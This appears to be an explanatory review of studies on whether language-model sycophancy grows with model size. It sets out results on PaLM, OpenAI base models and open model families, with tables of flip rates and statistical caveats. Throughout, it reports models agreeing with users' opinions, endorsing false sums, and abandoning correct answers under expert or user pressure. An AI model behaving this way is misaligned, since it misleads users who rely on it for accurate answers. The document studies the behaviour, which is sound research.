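Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy rose with size up to 52 billion parameters, according to *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, did not reduce it and sometimes increased it. Large pretrained models already agreed with users before any such training, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts. This was surprising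 because a pretrained model only predicts text, and the prompt gives little sign of whether the assistant in the dialogue will be agreeable. The models that Perez and colleagues tested were internal to Anthropic, so outsiders could check the claim only on other series of models.

### Three sizes of PaLM

Jerry Wei and colleagues put the same questions to PaLM base models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples from each of the three topics. (A different Wei, Jason, led the study of U-shaped scaling on PaLM.) When they removed the users' opinions, the models showed no preference for the answers that would have matched those opinions.

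| Change in size (billions of parameters) | Rise in agreement (points) | Tenfold steps | Tenfold slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 62 | 19.8 | 0.89 | 22 |
| 62 to 540 | 10.0 | 0.94 | 11 |

A straight line through the three results rises by 16 points per tenfold increase in size. If the only estimate of noise is the scatter around that line, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −26 to 59 and p is 0.13. The evidence for a rise is much stronger if noise is estimated from other models. Agreement differs by 29.8 points between the smallest and the largest model, and chance could plausibly produce a gap that large only if runs of the same size had a standard deviation above about 11 points. The repeated training runs described earlier mostly varied by less than 5 points.

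The slowdown is much less certain. The slope halves, but the 62-billion-parameter model lies only 5.3 points above the straight line between the other two, which is within the normal range of chance if the standard deviation exceeds 2.2 points. The rise may be leveling off, as a score with a ceiling of 100% eventually must, or the middle run may have scored a few points high by chance. Three single runs can't show which explanation is right, and the forecast depends on it. A model ten times larger than PaLM's largest would gain 16 points at the average slope, 11 at the latest slope, and about 5 if the slope halved again.

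Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason why larger models should be more sycophantic, but they suggest that larger models may be better at identifying which answer fits the user's opinion. A model that can't identify that answer will score about 50% however strongly it tends to agree. Part of the rise could therefore come from better reading comprehension. One could test this by asking each model which answer the user would pick, then measuring agreement only on the questions where the model identifies that answer correctly.

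Instruction tuning also had a large effect. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's agreement by 26.0 points, more than the step from 8 to 62 billion parameters did.

### The re-run on OpenAI's models

In 2023 an outside researcher tested OpenAI's models on the language-research questions. In a quick first run, the small base model curie matched the user's view 48% of the time, and davinci, a base model with 175 billion parameters, did so 49% of the time. OpenAI has not confirmed curie's size, but outside estimates are around 7 billion parameters. If that is right, PaLM's average slope would imply a gap of about 23 points between the two models. Heavy agreement did appear after further training, with text-davinci-002 scoring 95% and text-davinci-003 scoring 93%. A cleaner second run also found no rise with size among the base models.

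Perez suggested that the metric might explain the difference. The re-run averaged the probability that a model gave to the matching answer, while the original counted the questions on which that answer was the more probable. A model that gives the matching answer a probability of 55% on every question scores 55% by averaging and 100% by counting. But the results hardly changed when the researcher recalculated them by counting.

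The prompts also differed slightly, because the original ones ended with the words "I believe the best answer is". Adding these words changed the results only slightly, raising davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowering davinci-002, a newer base model, from 53.5% to 52.6%.

A third possibility was that Anthropic's starting models weren't really base models. In earlier work, the company had tuned models to imitate conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before applying human feedback, and this might have made larger models more agreeable than smaller ones. Perez replied that the 2022 study had not used this step. The disagreement remains unexplained. Different pretraining data are an obvious possible cause, but neither company has published its data.

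Newer base models don't settle whether sycophancy rises with size. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the 2022 questions on three open model families at every stage of training. The base models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, agreed with the user on 71.4%, 71.6% and 72.1% of questions. OpenAI's much larger davinci scored about 54%, so a high score doesn't require a large model. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues covered all three topics, had another model judge the written answers, and left out unclear answers.

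By the end of training, all three models agreed with the user on 92% to 94% of questions. These near-identical scores are not evidence that size has no effect, because the models span less than half an order of magnitude in size and each was pretrained differently. The scores are also so close to 100% that this test could barely detect a further rise in larger assistants.

The 2022 prompts also combine two cues, a biography and an opinion, so agreement could rise because larger models are better at guessing what such a person believes. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated a user's stated opinion from a label for the user's political identity. Some of their 13 models responded more to the opinion and others more to the label. They didn't include a series of models of different sizes, so their results can't show whether better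 guessing explains a rise with size.

### Fifty-six models and a false answer

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) distinguishes opinion sycophancy from factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer that anyone could verify. Giving up a correct answer is an error, but agreeing with a user's opinion isn't always a fault, because users may reasonably want advice that fits their values.

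A model can reject a false claim when asked neutrally and still agree with a user who endorses it. Wei and colleagues also gave instruction-tuned PaLM models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest rejected nearly every sum when the user expressed no view. When the user agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to agree too. One example introduced the user as a mathematics professor.

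The 56-model study is the broadest test of size. Its models come from six families, range from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, and include base and instruction-tuned versions. Each question offered a true answer and a plausible false one. De Marez and colleagues kept a question for a model only if the model preferred the true answer without pressure and had produced it in at least one of 20 free attempts. They then added one of 13 kinds of social cue. Eight endorsed the false answer: a user's belief at four levels of certainty, an expert, a random person, a majority, and a bribe. The other five were controls that endorsed no answer, such as a user claiming to be a professor.

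Models switched to the false answer 55% of the time when an expert endorsed it, 47% when the user was very sure and 17% when the user was very unsure. In every control, they switched less than 1% of the time. The switches therefore came from endorsement of a particular answer, not from social cues in general.

A model's lead is how strongly it prefers the truth before any pressure:

lead = ln P(true answer) − ln P(false answer)

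The push is the amount by which pressure reduces the lead, and the model flips if the push is larger than the lead. Two models can therefore have the same flip rate even if their leads and pushes differ. The table compares the smallest and largest models within each family. The first two rows are medians in natural-log units, where a gain of 2.9 multiplies the odds of the true answer by about 18.

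| From smallest to largest model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Change in lead | +2.9 | +7.7 |
| Change in resistance to the push | −0.9 | +1.4 |
| Comparisons in which the larger model favors the truth more under pressure | 81% | 94% |
| Flip rate across all sizes | No clear trend | Falls |

In instruction-tuned models, the flip rate fell with size on both loosely and firmly held answers, with rank correlations of −0.70 or stronger. In base models, the correlations were between −0.35 and 0.35. With around 23 base models, a rank correlation has to exceed roughly 0.4 in magnitude to be significant, so base models could still have a modest trend in either direction.

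The flat overall flip rate also hides a difference between the largest and smallest base models in a family. On questions that both could answer correctly, the largest kept 716 answers that the smallest changed, and changed only 129 that the smallest kept. One possible reason the overall rate is flat is that each model was tested only on questions it could answer correctly. For larger models, these include harder questions, on which they may be more likely to change their answers.

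Instruction tuning helped large models more reliably than small ones. De Marez and colleagues matched 23 base models with their tuned versions and compared each model's flip rate under the kind of pressure that worked best on it. Tuning lowered this worst-case rate in 17 pairs and raised it in six. Five of those six have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other is Qwen3-14B. Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, the median increase was 42 points and the median decrease was 9. A sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, gives p = 0.006 for the half of the pairs with larger models and 0.77 for the half with smaller ones.

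Averaged over all the pairs and kinds of pressure, tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%, a benefit of 7.0 points. This average comes from 28,704 comparisons, but treating them as independent would be pseudoreplication, because they involve only 87 distinct questions and 23 pairs of models. Resampling questions gave an interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points for the benefit. When the researchers resampled model pairs instead, the benefit was no longer clearly different from zero, because its direction depends on size. The average is therefore good evidence about these 23 pairs but not about instruction tuning in general.

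Earlier work on facts was less consistent. De Marez and colleagues cite two studies in which larger or more accurate models were harder to sway, one in which larger Llama 2 assistants were easier to sway with explanations, and one in which resistance had no clear relation to size.

### Beyond 10 billion parameters

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* finds a similar pattern in newer assistants. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein asked 14 instruction-tuned models 42,608 factual questions, alone and with a user's suggestion in 21 wordings. Among questions a model had answered correctly on its own, the share it got wrong after a false suggestion fell with size. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, after which the trend leveled off. Larger models were no better at correcting their own wrong answers after a false suggestion.

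More accurate models also gave in less, with a correlation of −0.73 between accuracy and giving in. Larger models may therefore resist mainly because they are more accurate.

Four of the study's 14 models are mixtures of experts, so their positions on the size axis depend on whether it shows total or active parameters. The two Qwen3 models swap places if it shows active parameters. Llama 4 Scout wrote most of the false answers and was also one of the models tested, which could make its own result unusual.

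Yao and colleagues tested larger models: Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 at four sizes from 7 to 72 billion. They also separated lead from push. The sentence "I think the answer is X" pushed Qwen2.5 base models by 1.4 to 2.8 units at every size, and the largest pushes among the tuned Qwen2.5 models came at 32 and 72 billion. So the push didn't shrink with size, whereas De Marez and colleagues found that it did in tuned models. The two studies used different questions, different wordings and mostly different sizes, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

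The result also depends on who makes the claim. In the smallest Qwen2.5 base model, the user's opinion carried 0.5 units more weight than a professor's, but in the largest it carried 0.5 units less. In the tuned versions, the user's opinion went from carrying 0.25 units more weight to 1.8 units less. A test with only one kind of speaker would not show this shift.

Yao and colleagues propose that two different behaviors explain much of the disagreement in the literature. Base models already defer to claims in a prompt, but the tendency to give way when a user objects mostly appears in later training. In their main experiments, the sentence "I think the answer is X" changed between 12% and 52% of a tuned model's correct answers when it came before the question, and between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply. This distinction helps explain why researchers disagree about the origin of sycophancy,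 but it can't explain the result of the re-run on OpenAI's models, which used the same kind of single prompt as the 2022 study.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that larger models held their position for more turns in conversation and changed it less often. This agrees with the results on factual questions, although some of the conversations were debates or unethical requests with no factual answer.

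*SyPS* covers social sycophancy, such as siding with users whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. It gave nine models each situation in eight wordings and measured how often the model's verdict changed. A model scores zero if it sides with the user in all eight wordings or in none. The 70-billion-parameter model's low score therefore shows that its verdicts were stable, not that it was less sycophantic. It is also the only model above 14 billion parameters, with a leverage of about 0.75 in a straight-line fit. Adding a request for reassurance to the prompt raised agreement with unsupported statements by 22 points, and adding an instruction to judge independently lowered it by 20.

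### The earlier steps, applied in order

The first question is whether the models differ mainly in size, because models of the same size can vary widely in sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters each, and their agreement with false opinions ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. Seven draws from a bell curve typically span 2.7 standard deviations, so this range implies a standard deviation of about 18 points among models of this size. If the PaLM results had come from models in different families, a rise of 30 points would have been unremarkable. The steep fall that Shah and colleagues found in six vision-language models has this weakness.

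None of these studies trained a model of the same size twice from scratch, so they don't show how much sycophancy varies between training runs. In the claim-framing study, accuracy varied by at most 0.3 points across five random seeds, but those seeds affected only how a finished model generated its answers. Readers have to use estimates of training-run noise from other behaviors.

For opinions, the evidence of a trend comes from very few series. Results from three sizes would fall in perfect order one time in three even if size had no effect, so PaLM supports a trend because its rise is large. Pooling PaLM's slope of 16 with the slope of about 1 between OpenAI's two base models gives an average of 8. With only two families, the 95% interval for a typical slope runs from −90 to 107, so the slope could be steeply negative or steeply positive. The 2022 series adds a third family with a rise,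 but three developers with such different results still don't establish a general rule.

The evidence for a trend on factual questions is considerably stronger, because the trend has the same direction in several model families and in separate studies. These studies are not fully independent, since most of them include Qwen and Llama models.

No series of models is long enough to test whether opinion sycophancy reverses with size, although a reversal is quite plausible. Small models may fail to recognize which answer fits the user, and developers may train their largest assistants not to defer. Wei and colleagues noticed in preliminary tests that ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy, even though sycophancy rose with size in PaLM. On factual questions, instruction tuning clearly goes from harmful to helpful on average as models grow, but the pattern is not clear within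 every family. Only Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 switched from harm to benefit once, while the other four families went back and forth.

Fitting a curve adds little. PaLM's rise and the claim-framing study's fall both appear to flatten, so a straight line through either would probably exaggerate the change in larger models. The rate of yielding on facts can't fall below zero, which may explain some of the flattening.

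Almost nothing supports extrapolating to today's leading assistants. Developers usually don't publish the sizes of these models, and the models' later training differs greatly from PaLM's. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots sycophancy against release date and finds only a small rise since 2024, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Because this is a trend over time, it neither supports nor contradicts a trend with size.

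### The strongest claim that each body of evidence supports

| Evidence | Behavior | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, 2022 | Agreeing with opinions | Agreement rose with size up to 52 billion parameters in one developer's series |
| PaLM, in Wei and colleagues | Agreeing with opinions | Agreement rose between 8 and 540 billion parameters, with an unknown shape |
| OpenAI's base models, 2023 | Agreeing with opinions | A steep rise is not a general property of base models |
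| Yang and colleagues | Agreeing with opinions | Some base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters already agree well above chance |
| De Marez and colleagues | Yielding on facts | Larger instruction-tuned models usually yield less, from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters |
| *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* | Yielding on facts | Newer assistants show the same direction, mostly below 10 billion parameters |
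| Yao and colleagues | Weight given to a claim about a fact | The weight does not clearly fall between 7 and 72 billion parameters |
| *SyPS* | Changing a social judgment with the wording | Size alone is a poor guide, especially from 7 to 14 billion parameters |

The claim that larger language models are more sycophantic does not hold in general. Agreement with users' opinions rose with size in Anthropic's 2022 models and in PaLM, but not in OpenAI's base models. On factual questions, the evidence best supports nearly the opposite claim, that larger open assistants tend to give up correct answers less often, at least up to about 10 billion parameters.

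The most useful missing study would be fairly easy to run because the 56 models are openly available. Researchers could put the 2022 opinion questions to the same base and tuned versions that De Marez and colleagues tested on facts. They should record the probabilities as well as the choices, run a version without the biographies, and ask each model which answer the user would prefer. Each of the six families would then have one slope for opinions and another for facts. If the slopes had opposite signs, the 2022 claim and the 2026 results could both be right about the behavior they measured. If sycophancy fell with size on both, the rise in PaLM would look more like an effect of its training than of its size.
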